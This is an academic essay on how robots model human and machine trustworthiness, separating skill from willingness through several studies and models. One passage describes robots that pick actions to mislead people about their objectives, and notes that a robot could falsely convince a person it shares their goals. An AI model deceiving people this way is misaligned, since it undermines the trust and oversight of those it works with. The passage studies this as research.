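Suppose the firefighter searches a room and misses someone in it. She may have lacked the skill to find them, or she may have only glanced around because she wanted to finish quickly. The robot that relied on her records the same failure in both cases. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict the same data, so the data cannot show which is true.

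Collecting more results does not show whether a trustee fails through lack of skill or because they have a different aim. Suppose the chance of success is the chance that the trustee is skilled enough multiplied by the chance that their aim matches the trustor's, much as Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply ability by willingness. If the firefighter succeeds in 45 per cent of rooms, the two chances could be 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 0.9. Results from another thousand rooms would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the robot needs other evidence, such as which rooms she entered or how long she stayed in them.

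Successes can also leave a trustee's aim unclear. One robot might always head for the nearest room, and another for the room with the most people. As long as the nearest room is also the fullest, they make the same choices and save the same people. An observer can tell their aims apart only when the fullest room is further away.

### A lie that lowers estimated skill

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues propose treating honesty as one more capability in their hypercube, where the robot keeps a lower and an upper bound on each capability. An invented example shows what happens when someone lies.

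The robot scores tasks by the skill and honesty they require. It is considering whether to have the firefighter steady a ladder while it watches, which requires 0.4 in skill and 0.1 in honesty. Because it has no evidence about her yet, its trust in her for this task is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Before that, she has to search a room alone. This requires 0.5 in skill and 0.7 in honesty, because nobody can check her report. She reports the room clear without going in, and another team later finds a survivor there. The robot records a failure and lowers both upper bounds, to 0.5 for skill and 0.7 for honesty. Its trust in her for the ladder becomes:

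(0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.17

She told a lie, but almost all of the fall comes from the skill term, the robot's estimate of how well she holds ladders, which drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The honesty term drops only from 0.9 to 0.86.

Lowering both bounds after a single failure causes part of this error. Bayes' rule gives 0.46, but this value is still an average over explanations with very different consequences.

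| What the robot assumes about the failure | Trust for the ladder |
|---|---|
| Both bounds fall (the hypercube's rule) | 0.17 |
| The cause is unknown (Bayes' rule) | 0.46 |
| She had the skill but not the honesty | 0.86 |
| She had the honesty but not the skill | 0.20 |

A varied set of tasks would help separate honesty from skill. If the trustee fails while the robot is watching, dishonesty is an unlikely cause, so the failure is stronger evidence about her skill. The simulation by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues included many random tasks that demanded a lot of one capability and little of the other. This approach requires someone to score in advance how much honesty each task demands, and the trustee has to behave the same way whether or not she suspects a test.

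### Trustees that wait for higher stakes

Some trustees behave well only while it benefits them. Suppose a contractor earns 1 point for each job done properly and expects to do 20 more jobs for the same client. If he steals, he loses the client and those 20 points. He would therefore gain by stealing something worth 50 points, but not something worth less than 20.

A client cannot foresee this from a record of performance. In the Beta model of Guo and Yang, with the example values used earlier (α = 60, β = 40 and a gain of 20 for each success), 20 honest jobs raise the client's trust from 0.60 to 0.92. If the client then hands over the goods worth 50 and the contractor steals them, trust falls only to 0.84, because one failure has little effect after a long record of success.

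The hypercube would handle honesty better if it set each job's honesty requirement by how tempting it is to be dishonest in that job. Success at jobs that require 0.2 in honesty would then raise the lower bound only to 0.2, so the honesty term for a job that requires 0.9 would rise only from 0.10 to 0.125. But how tempting a job is depends on what the trustee wants, which the client is trying to find out.

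A trustee can also mislead someone who watches its choices. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) studies games in which a robot knows both its own objective and the person's, while the person knows only their own and learns about the robot's from its actions. A "trusting" person assumes that the robot acts as if they already knew its objective, and so that it has no reason to try to influence their beliefs about it. A robot that plans around this assumption can choose actions for the impression they give.

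In the user study, such robots convinced people that the human and robot had different objectives, and people responded by doing more of the work themselves. The purpose was benign, since a robot that helps too much can leave a person with nothing to do. Participants' ratings of how well they could tell the robot's objective did not differ significantly from those for a comparison robot (p = 0.38). A robot with worse aims could use the same technique to falsely convince a person that it shared their objective.

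### When more skill does more harm

In the capability model, a more skilled trustee never gets a lower trust value. This makes sense if the worst a trustee can do is fail, but a trustee whose aims oppose the truster's can do harm by achieving them.

Suppose a trustee has skill *s* and there is a chance *q* that its aims are opposed to the trustor's. If it succeeds, the trustor gains *G* when their aims match and loses *L* when they are opposed. If it fails, nothing happens. The expected value of relying on it is:

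*s* × [(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*]

Skill multiplies the expression in brackets, which is negative when *q* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible gain *G* is 10 and the possible loss *L* is 100, this threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09.

| Chance of opposed aims | Value at skill 0.5 | Value at skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.25 | 4.05 |
| 0.20 | −6.00 | −10.80 |

When the chance of opposed aims is 20 per cent, the trustor should rely on neither trustee, and the more skilled one is more dangerous. A model that estimates only skill would rank the more skilled trustee higher.

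The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on the assumptions. If the trustor lost 10 whenever a well-meaning trustee failed, skill would also prevent that loss, and more skill would be an advantage until *q* reached 0.17. Supervision that limits the possible loss also raises the threshold. The example also assumes that a trustee is equally good at helping and harming, but a good searcher may be a poor liar.

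### What people infer about a drone's aims

People usually see more of a trustee than its results. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested whether people use this extra information to judge capability and intention separately. They use "intention" to mean what people believe a robot is trying to achieve, which in most of the experiment was how much risk it was willing to take.

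The 400 participants, recruited online, decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to fly. Half believed that a robot was making the drone's choices and half believed that another player was, but the same software made them in both groups. Each group was split among four types of drone, which were either capable or less capable and either bold or cautious.

There were three tasks, each with a choice of two locations:

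- *Searching.* The drone photographed targets, and the locations differed in weather and in number of targets. A capable drone succeeded 100 per cent of the time in clear weather, 83 per cent in rain and 66 per cent in a thunderstorm. A less capable one succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms.
- *Mapping.* The weather was the same at both locations, but one gave a wide map of low accuracy and the other a narrow map of high accuracy.
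- *Fire-fighting.* The locations differed in the intensity of the fire and the number of targets.

Mapping required the same capability as searching, since the drone again took photographs in various weather conditions, but neither location was riskier than the other. Fire-fighting again involved a choice between more and less risk, but it required a new capability.

A formula set how bold the drone was. It chose the location with the higher expected utility, where the utility of *n* points is:

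U(*n*) = (1 − e^(−α*n*)) / α

The constant α was 0.8 for cautious drones and −0.2 for bold ones. Suppose a capable drone can get 2 points in clear weather or 5 in a thunderstorm. If it is cautious, the expected utilities are 1.00 for clear weather and 0.81 for the storm, so the drone stays in clear weather. If it is bold, they are 2.46 and 5.67, so the drone flies into the storm.

Participants began with five rounds of searching. In each round, they said which location they would choose and which they expected the drone to choose. They then either let the drone decide or spent points to steer it themselves. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. They saw no results during mapping and fire-fighting, so they had to rely on what they had learned from searching.

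Participants formed separate impressions of the drones' capability and risk-taking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated capable drones 0.52 for capability and less capable ones 0.29. They rated bold drones 0.66 for risk-taking and cautious ones 0.42. They could tell the two qualities apart because they saw where the drone chose to go as well as whether it succeeded.

Caution could still hide a lack of skill. At the end, participants picked one of four descriptions of their drone. Among those who believed another player was in control of a less capable, cautious drone, only 25 per cent described it correctly, while 52.5 per cent called it highly capable and cautious. In the robot group, 52.5 per cent described it correctly and 22.5 per cent called it highly capable and cautious. Xie and colleagues suggest that this drone looked capable because it chose safe options and so succeeded more often.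 A success in clear weather is weak evidence of capability. If someone starts out thinking the two levels of capability equally likely, it raises the probability that the drone is capable only from 0.50 to 0.60, whereas a success in a storm would show for certain that the drone is capable.

Impressions of capability and intention also carried over to new tasks differently. Xie and colleagues measured how much each rating changed between searching and the later task, so a smaller change means better transfer. In the robot group, capability ratings changed by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting, while intention ratings changed by 0.22 and 0.16 respectively. Intention therefore transferred better to fire-fighting, as the researchers had predicted, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly describes it as transferring better to mapping.

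People's ratings of the robot's capability and intention both predicted how much they said they trusted it. Trust was 4.2 points higher for every 10 points (out of 100) of rated capability, and 1.8 points higher for every 10 points of rated intention.

Participants were more likely to delegate when the drone's attitude to risk matched their own. The published coefficients imply that a 10-point rise in the drone's rated appetite for risk lowered the odds of delegating by 16 per cent among participants who preferred the safer location and raised them by 24 per cent among those who preferred the riskier one. A 10-point rise in rated capability raised the odds by about 10 per cent for everyone.

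Xie and colleagues then removed parts of their model of delegation and compared the versions using AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for extra terms (lower is better). AIC rose by 83.6 when they removed intention and by 39.3 when they removed capability. It was 82.0 higher for a model that used only overall trust than for the full model, so a single trust rating left out much of what people based their decisions on.

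The gap between 83.6 and 39.3 probably exaggerates the importance of intention. The paper also reports BIC, which penalises each extra term more heavily. Judging by the differences between the two scores, dropping intention removed three terms, while dropping capability removed two. The three probably included the participant's own preference, so the 83.6 measures more than the drone's perceived intention.

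The game's design also made matching preferences important, because a participant who expected the drone to go where she wanted had no reason to pay to steer it herself. Participants rated the drone after deciding, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their decisions.

People who thought they were working with another person reported more trust (p = 0.01) and believed that their partner's aims were closer to their own (p = 0.04), but they did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32).

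The experiment shows that people can distinguish a drone's aims from its abilities when its choices are visible and it has no reason to hide them. The drones differed from participants only in their preferences about risk or accuracy. None lied or worked against the participants.

### Inferring aims and abilities together

Robots can also infer what an agent wants from its choices, using a family of methods called *inverse reinforcement learning*. These methods start with a description of the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take and their effects. They then use a candidate reward function, which gives each situation a score, to calculate how an agent would act to get the highest total. If the agent's actual behaviour differs, they adjust the scores and repeat the calculation.

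Inferring an agent's reward function requires a record of its actions, since results alone would not show which options it passed over. Even with that record, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a function that scores every situation zero fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Researchers add constraints or rules of thumb to choose among the candidates.

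A more serious difficulty is that these methods usually assume the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons why people are not: they plan with biases, react to risk, hold false beliefs about the world, or act in order to teach someone else. A firefighter who walks past a room because she cannot move the beam across its door may seem not to care about the people inside. Capability models take the trustee's aims for granted in order to estimate its skill, and inverse reinforcement learning usually does the reverse.

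Lee and colleagues estimate both at once. They separate what an agent attempts from whether the attempt succeeds:

chance of the next situation = sum over success and failure of [chance of the next situation given that result × chance of that result given the action]

The first factor describes how the world works, which both partners are assumed to know. The second is the agent's capability, which the robot learns by counting successes and failures for each type of action. If the robot starts with a count of one success and one failure, and then sees the firefighter try and fail to lift a beam four times, its estimate of her chance of lifting the beam falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The same four attempts are also strong evidence that she wants the beam moved, which a record of failure alone could not have shown.

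In a test of the method, 28 people each worked with a real robot to collect items on a shopping list. Only the person knew what was on the list, and they could not tell the robot. The person could not pick up corrosive cleaning agents, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. People couldn't see that half of the yellow cups were faulty, so they picked a good one 50 per cent of the time, while the robot did so 80 per cent of the time. A robot that assumed its partner could pick up anything might conclude that someone who left the cleaning agent alone did not want it.

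Half of the participants worked with a robot that learned about both the list and the person's abilities. It also earned extra reward for giving the person an accurate idea of its own abilities, for example by hovering over the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. The other half worked with a robot that inferred only the list. Lee and colleagues excluded four people who failed a consistency check. Over the last three of five rounds, teams with the first robot scored higher (p = 0.002), and at the end these participants reported more trust in their robot than the other participants did in theirs (p = 0.04). They were not significantly more likely to say that it could infer their intentions, so better teamwork may have contributed more to their trust than a sense that the robot understood them.

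The method requires observations of each action and its result, and a complete list of the goals the person might have. It also assumes that the person and robot are working towards the same goal and that the person's way of acting does not change. These assumptions suit a shopper who wants help, but not a strategic trustee, who acts differently once the stakes rise and whose real goal may not be on the list.

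A partner can also easily fake inability under this method. Participants could signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up, and the robot treated the signal as true. A partner who didn't want to do a job could send the same signal, and the robot would lower its estimate of their skill.

### Working out motives from payoffs

What a trustee stands to gain can also give some idea of its aims before it has done anything. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) uses payoff tables from game theory, which list what each party gets for every combination of choices. One of its examples is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another is supposed to catch them. Suppose that, for the first person, being caught is worth 10, hitting the ground is worth −100, and staying upright is worth 0.

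In their framework, a situation calls for trust if it meets three conditions:

- if the trustor takes the trusting action, the result depends on what the trustee does;
- if the trustor does not take it, the result hardly depends on the trustee;
- the trustor does best if the trustee honours the trust, worst if the trustee violates it, and somewhere in between by not trusting.

The trustor must also believe that the trustee is likely enough to honour the trust. Wagner and colleagues measure the risk as the possible loss multiplied by its probability, and compare it with the risk the trustor will accept. Here the difference between a catch and a fall is 110, so a 5 per cent chance of a fall gives a risk of 5.5, and a 10 per cent chance gives a risk of 11. Someone who cares only about the average result should lean back if the risk is below 10, which means a chance of a fall below about 9 per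 cent. This threshold is the same as in the example of the skilled trustee with opposed aims, because the gain and the loss are the same.

Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions by giving 128 people short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out of a building. When a story met the conditions, 93 per cent of responses agreed that the situation called for trust. When a story did not meet them, only 66 per cent of responses agreed that the situation did not call for trust.

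A partner's weakness and unwillingness both make a fall more likely, and the framework combines them into one probability. The trustor's payoffs alone cannot separate them, so a model also needs the partner's payoffs. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory to analyse these. It divides each person's payoffs into a part that depends on their own choice, a part that depends on the other's choice and a part that depends on the combination of the two choices.

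For example, suppose the catcher gets 5 in gratitude for a catch, loses 20 in shame for a fall, and gets nothing if nobody leans back. Averaged over the other person's two choices, catching is worth 2.5 to him and not catching is worth −10, so his interests favour catching by 12.5. If someone pays him 40 to step aside, not catching is worth 10 on average, and his interests now favour not catching by 7.5. His strength and his record of catches are the same as before, so only the change in payoffs shows that he has become a worse person to rely on.

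Someone has to assign numbers to the payoffs. Money is easy to count, but shame and gratitude are not, and they often determine what a trustee does. A selfish trustee who can keep an investment has no reason to return any of it, so an investor who expects selfishness should never invest. In experiments, many people invest anyway, and many trustees return money. A robot can include fairness or guilt in the trustee's payoffs, but it then has to guess how much this trustee cares about them.

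People may also ignore the risks that the payoffs describe. Wagner and colleagues had a robot lead people to a meeting room, sometimes going in circles on the way. They then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed in a different direction from an emergency exit sign. The framework predicted that people who had seen the robot get lost would not follow it, but 27 of 29 followed it or stood by it. Many participants had not noticed the exit sign, and some did not believe they were in danger. If people did not see that they had a choice, they may not have been trusting the robot when they followed it.

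Suspicion about aims may not change behaviour either. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked university dormitory. Of the fifteen people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, thirteen let it in. This is hard to reconcile with the drone experiment, where perceived intention predicted delegation. A possible reason is that the drone's choices could immediately lose points, while people had to confront the robot at the door to refuse it.

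A robot can also use payoff tables to act as trustor. Wagner and colleagues had a small humanoid robot play an investment game against an experimenter who wore costumes to pass for ten different partners. In each round the robot could invest up to 4 chips, which tripled in value, and the partner decided how many to return. Five of the partners followed a rule designed to signal trust. In the sixth round, they gave back everything they had received. A robot without the framework missed the signal and settled into investing 1 chip a round, which left it with 4 chips and the partner with 2. A robot with the framework recognised the signal and invested all 4 chips. The partner returned 6 of the resulting 12, so each ended the round with 6.

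The experimenter's rule was to reward the robot for this response, but a strategic partner could have sent the same signal. Such a partner would have given everything back in the sixth round and kept all 12 chips in the seventh, making twice as much over the two rounds as the one who shared. The robot would have had identical evidence about both partners up to the seventh round.

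## When the trustee is a person: skill and willingness

Suppose the robot in the damaged building must decide whether to leave the basement to the firefighter. She can search it, but she may decide that the stairwell is more urgent, stop halfway because she is exhausted, or report a search that she did not finish. A robot running a fixed search routine can fail in fewer ways. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make a similar distinction, holding that performance is enough for judging a robot, but that a robot judging a person must also consider honesty, benevolence and integrity.

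### One standard for robots and another for people

The double standard makes sense for the machines that shaped the early research. An autopilot can fail to hold a course, but it cannot decide that another job matters more. A pilot who relies on it needs to know how well it works and in what conditions.

Judging performance alone suits simpler machines better than robots that choose between tasks or between ways of doing them. In the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues, people's decisions to delegate depended on both how capable the drone seemed and how much risk they thought it would take.

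The other half of the standard is also too general. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single model of trust suits every situation. Integrity may matter in search and rescue, where a teammate may have to make moral decisions, while ability may be all that matters on an assembly line. The paper suggests describing the task before choosing what to measure, including how serious a failure would be and how urgent the work is. Urgency can change the decision to rely on someone without changing the estimate of their trustworthiness. A rescuer who is short of time may let someone she wouldn't otherwise trust with the job help carry a victim.

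How much the trustor needs to judge willingness depends on how much choice the task leaves to the trustee, and on whether the trustor would object to some of the possible choices. People usually have more choice than robots, but a worker on a closely supervised production line may have less than a drone.

In practice, though, robots are easier to test than people. Engineers can run a copy of a robot through thousands of trials before anyone relies on it, and the results apply to every robot with the same hardware and software. A firefighter's teammates have only her own record, and she may behave differently when she knows she is being tested.

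### What robots' models of people measure

Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020), in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, complained that most research studied people's trust in machines and neglected machines' trust in people. They proposed a model that tracks both at once, so that the robot can act on them and the person does not have to watch it all the time.

The review by Vinanzi and colleagues covers research up to the end of 2023 and includes 101 papers. Fifty of them model a robot's own trust in another agent. Of these, 40 cover trust in people and 12 cover trust in other robots, with two counted in both groups. Only 10 of the 101 papers model trust in both directions, and all 10 use deterministic formulas, which give a single value with no measure of uncertainty.

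The near-even split between natural and artificial trust may overstate the attention that artificial trust receives. Vinanzi and colleagues excluded models obtained only by fitting a regression to trust ratings from an earlier user study. This probably removed more models of natural trust than of artificial trust, since only people can fill in a trust questionnaire.

Robots' models of people follow the double standard only loosely. Of the 40 papers on trust in people, 17 use the person's task performance as an input, and fewer use behavioural cues. Others predict what the person will do, for example by checking whether they are in the shared workspace, or estimate the person's capability in advance. Most of these methods again assess skill or reliability. Only a few projects in the review aim to identify partners who might deliberately mislead a robot or hijack a team's mission.

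Performance is a convenient input because a robot on an assembly line can measure it without asking questions. But performance depends on both skill and willingness, so a worker who slows down because the parts are hard to fit produces the same figures as one who slows down in protest at a new shift pattern.

### Hidden qualities and visible cues

*Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022), by a group at Delft University of Technology, applies Castelfranchi and Falcone's split between competence ("can do") and willingness ("will do") to a human trustee.

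A robot cannot observe a person's skill or willingness directly, so the group borrows two terms from Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta's work on trust. *Krypta* are a person's hidden qualities, and *manifesta* are the visible signs from which others infer them. A firefighter's knowledge of buildings is part of her krypta, and how quickly she finds the stairs is one of her manifesta.

For krypta, the model uses the ability, benevolence and integrity of Mayer and colleagues. Each has proposed signs:

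- Ability shows in how well and how quickly someone works, and in how well they use their tools.
- Benevolence shows in voluntary help, especially if someone helps one teammate more than others.
- Integrity shows in whether someone keeps commitments, tells the truth and treats teammates alike.

The 2022 model links ability to competence, and benevolence and integrity to willingness. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) links all three to willingness. This is plausible, because people often avoid jobs they do badly. This link also means that a robot cannot estimate "can do" and "will do" separately and treat them as independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula does by multiplying them.

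The model also includes *strategy*, which is how a person weighs the effort of a task against its reward. Someone with a good memory for places may easily fetch an item that another person would spend several minutes searching for. Even if the two care equally about the team, the first is more likely to accept the job.

### Lying and giving up in a simulated supermarket

The 2024 paper tests these ideas in an online game with 54 people, recruited through the researchers' own networks. Each participant played a worker in a supermarket drawn as a flat grid. Two artificial agents, X and Z, stood beside baskets and asked for products. Participants had ten minutes to help as often as they liked, each time choosing an agent, looking for the product in the aisles and bringing it back.

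A participant who had accepted a request could press "Collected" without bringing the product, which counted as a lie, or press "Give up". The game kept a personal score and a team score:

| Action | Personal score | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the product | +10 | +10 |
| Lying about it | +10 | −5 |
| Giving up | −5 | −5 |

To produce more variety in behaviour, Centeio Jorge and colleagues gave each of three groups a different version of the game, while a fourth group played the plain version. The first group could see every product from anywhere in the shop. The second imagined that agent X was a friend, and X spoke in a friendlier way and had the same colour as the participant's own figure. The third imagined having a temporary job that paid in proportion to their personal score.

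Afterwards, participants rated their own ability, their benevolence towards agent X and their integrity. The researchers compared these ratings with the cues that an agent could have recorded:

| Quality | Cue in the game | Correlation with self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time per product | −0.2 |
| Ability | Steps per product | 0.0 |
| Ability | Steps per unit of time | 0.2 |
| Benevolence | Share of deliveries that went to agent X | 0.3 |
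| Integrity | Telling the truth | 0.1 |
| Integrity | Not giving up | 0.0 |
| Integrity | Being equally honest with both agents | 0.2 |
| Integrity | Being equally committed to both agents | 0.0 |

The benevolence cue did best. The analysis gave a 98 per cent probability that its correlation with the rating was above zero, but a correlation of 0.3 means that the two share only about 9 per cent of their variance. The cue also gives impartial people lower scores. Fifteen participants said they had tried to help both agents equally, which would put their share near one half and make them look less benevolent towards X than someone who ignored Z.

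Some of the cues also correlated strongly with the number of deliveries or with the share of X's requests that participants fulfilled, mostly because of how these measures are defined. People who spend less time on each product deliver more products in ten minutes, and people who direct more of their deliveries to X tend to fulfil more of X's requests.

Very few people lied or gave up, so the cues for integrity had almost nothing to measure. This is surprising because a lie earned as many personal points as a delivery and took only a click, so anyone who cared only about their personal score should have lied all the time. Sixteen of the 50 people who answered a question about their goals said they were trying to maximise that score. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt observed, since they played while on a call with the experimenter, or may have felt no urge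 to lie. An agent that predicted their behaviour from the points alone would have expected far more dishonesty.

The story about a friend changed feelings more than behaviour. People in that group rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 in the plain version, but the two groups divided their help similarly. Some participants said the questions about benevolence made no sense for these agents, and some did not see the agents as teammates.

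Most participants' goals concerned the task itself. Of the 50 participants, 39 wanted to collect as many products as possible and 34 wanted to collect them as fast as possible. About half chose products that were nearby or had a familiar icon. Only two set out to help X in particular. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that strategy probably predicts willingness better than benevolence or integrity does in short tasks like this one. An agent that had recorded which products a participant found easy could have predicted their next choice without assessing their character.

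The game could not show whether an agent can distinguish inability from unwillingness, because the researchers made the task easy enough for everyone to complete. They wanted every failure to be either a lie or a decision to give up. This avoided the identification problem by ruling out inability. They recommend that a future experiment also let people fail through lack of ability, with some way to tell the three kinds of failure apart.

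A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows how trustworthy the participants really were. *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) calls this lack of a true value the group's main challenge. Researchers who define trustworthiness, choose the measures and design the task themselves risk confirming their own assumptions, and people's opinions of themselves are a poor check. The paper proposes judging a model by the decisions it leads to. An agent that uses the model should achieve more than agents that trust their partner always, never or at random. This would test whether the model's estimate of a person's trustworthiness is useful, but a useful estimate could still misdescribe the person.

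### Telling helpers from tricksters

Deliberate deception is easier to study when the experimenter controls who deceives. In work that Vinanzi and colleagues summarise, a humanoid robot plays a game where it has to find a sticker, and a person tells it where to look. Some people are helpers, and others are tricksters who give false directions. The robot uses a Bayesian network, as OPTIMo does, but the robot's network represents both what the person knows and what they intend.

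An invented version with two hiding places shows why it needs both. Suppose that an informed helper points to the right place 90 per cent of the time, an informed trickster does so 10 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't know where the sticker is guesses right half the time. The robot starts by thinking the three equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the person may be | Before any advice | After one wrong tip | After four wrong tips |
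|---|---|---|---|
| Informed helper | 0.33 | 0.07 | Below 0.01 |
| Informed trickster | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Uninformed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

A run of bad advice points to deception, because an adviser who didn't know the answer would sometimes guess right. A trickster has to know the right answer to avoid it so reliably, so the results in this game separate skill from intention, which they could not do for the firefighter who missed someone in a room. The robot can use the trickster's advice by looking in the other place, where it will find the sticker 90 per cent of the time. A robot whose model recorded only a low success rate would ignore the advice and do no better than chance.

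The method detects only a clumsy trickster, because one who gives good advice half the time produces the same record as an uninformed person. The confusion does not matter for finding stickers, since both kinds of advice are worthless, but it matters if the robot later asks the same person to guard its charger. The robot could learn more by checking whether the person was watching when someone hid the sticker. If the person saw the hiding place and still gives poor advice, ignorance does not explain it. Even this check does not expose a trickster who gives honest advice until the stakes rise.

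### How language models judge people

Large language models can judge a person from a written description, without any record of working with them. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) tested five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5, on descriptions of five kinds of people: a senior manager, a friend seeking a business loan, a friend founding a charity, a trip instructor and a babysitter.

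The descriptions presented each person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. They also varied the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which made 144 combinations. For each description, the model recommended an amount, such as the size of the loan or the number of hours to leave a child with the babysitter. In the manager scenario, it answered questions about trust instead. It then rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity. Twelve repetitions of each combination, for five models and five scenarios, gave 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people answered the same questions, about 200 per scenario.

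Lerman and Dover treat the recommended amount as the model's "emulated trust", a measure of its output that implies nothing about an attitude behind it. The table compares how strongly that amount, or the trust score for the manager, correlated with ratings of competence and integrity.

| Scenario | Competence, GPT-5 | Competence, people | Integrity, GPT-5 | Integrity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
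| Manager | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Loan | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Trip instructor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

GPT-5 and the human participants responded similarly for the manager and the trip instructor, but differed widely on loans and babysitting. Part of the gap may come from the study's design. People differ in what they consider a large loan, and each person judged one case, whereas the same model judged the same descriptions repeatedly. Both the models and the people also gave their ratings just after choosing an amount, which could have made the ratings more consistent with the amounts.

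The models distinguished between the three qualities more than people did. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.72 in people's ratings of the manager, so those who thought the manager kind usually thought the manager honest too. The correlation in GPT-5's ratings was 0.34. The models' answers therefore fit the scheme of Mayer and colleagues more closely than people's answers do. The models may be avoiding a human error, or they may only be matching words in the description to words in the questionnaire.

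In the loan scenario, most of the models recommended less money for a benevolent borrower once competence and integrity were taken into account. The five models differed in the size of such effects and sometimes in their direction, so a finding about one model does not reliably apply to the others.

Gender, age and religion also affected the models' recommendations, mostly in decisions about money. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a male borrower than to a female one with the same description. Describing the borrower as Jewish raised the recommended loan by roughly $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. A 60-year-old charity founder received up to $1,700 more than a 20-year-old. The models showed little such bias for babysitters and trip instructors, and little for managers except in one older model.

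Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent biases in their human participants. The comparison is uneven, because data from about 200 people per scenario cannot reveal effects as small as 1,728 runs of a model can. The evidence of bias in the models does not depend on this comparison, because their recommended loans changed by thousands of dollars when borrowers differed only in a demographic label.

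### Privacy, fairness and the right to object

These results support a general objection to giving robots a model of human character. A firefighter's mistaken distrust of a robot harms the mission, but a robot that wrongly classes a firefighter as dishonest also harms her, since she may lose responsibilities or a job. A robot also has to watch people closely to form such a judgement. One possible use that Vinanzi and colleagues mention is a security robot that estimates shoppers' trustworthiness to pick out suspicious behaviour.

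Vinanzi and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models for fairness, test them on a varied group of people, and protect the personal data the models use. Developers should also tell people that a robot is assessing them and make the assessments open to explanation and challenge. Vinanzi and colleagues also want developers to consult those affected from the start, a method known as value-sensitive design. Workers could then help decide which errors are meaningful enough for a robot to count and what information it may collect.

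An audit can change one attribute and keep the rest of the description the same, as Lerman and Dover's experiment did. This finds bias that depends on a stated label, but bias that depends on a seemingly neutral cue is harder to find. In the supermarket game, participants who lived further from the server had slower connections. This could have made them seem less able, and an audit by gender, age and religion would have missed it.

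Getting consent means telling people that a robot is scoring their honesty. They have a strong claim to know this, but once they know, they may behave more honestly while the robot is watching. The supermarket participants may have done so. The robot would then learn how people act when watched, which is when it least needs to trust them. Consent also means less if workers who refuse the assessment lose their jobs.

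How the robot acts on its estimate matters as much as how it forms one. Vinanzi and colleagues ask whether a car that detects signs of impaired driving should take control or respect the driver's freedom. They also ask whether a robot that distrusts an instruction should refuse it or only advise against it. A warning requires less certainty than a refusal because the person can correct the robot's mistake on the spot, but it may not stop a drunk driver.

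The right to challenge an assessment is the most useful of the safeguards, and it is a reason to prefer models that record specific actions over models that assign a score for integrity. A firefighter can dispute a record that she reported a room clear without entering it, because a camera or a colleague may show otherwise. She can do little to dispute an integrity score of 0.6, because nobody can say what the correct score would be. A robot that only has to divide up the rooms could do without the score. It could ask her which rooms she is willing to take, note which ones she has finished, and send someone to check the rooms where a false report would be fatal.

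## Whether integrity and benevolence can belong to a machine

A firefighter has principles that she can keep or break, even if a robot that scores her integrity gets the score wrong. Some philosophers deny that a robot has principles. In their view, she can depend on a robot as she depends on her breathing apparatus, but she cannot trust it, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is honest or means her well.

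### Reliance, trust and betrayal

The argument starts from the distinction between reliance and trust that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). After someone has poisoned food on a local shop's shelves, customers may have to keep buying there. They still rely on the shop, but they no longer trust it. They may count on security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's interest in profit to make him careful. To trust him, they would have to count on his goodwill, meaning that he wants them to come to no harm.

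Trust also differs from reliance in that breaking it can be a betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. As a first approximation, Baier describes trust as accepting that another person could show ill will, or a lack of goodwill, without expecting it. Baier's later lecture *Trust* says that a trusting person believes in the other's goodwill and competence, of which capability-based accounts cover only competence.

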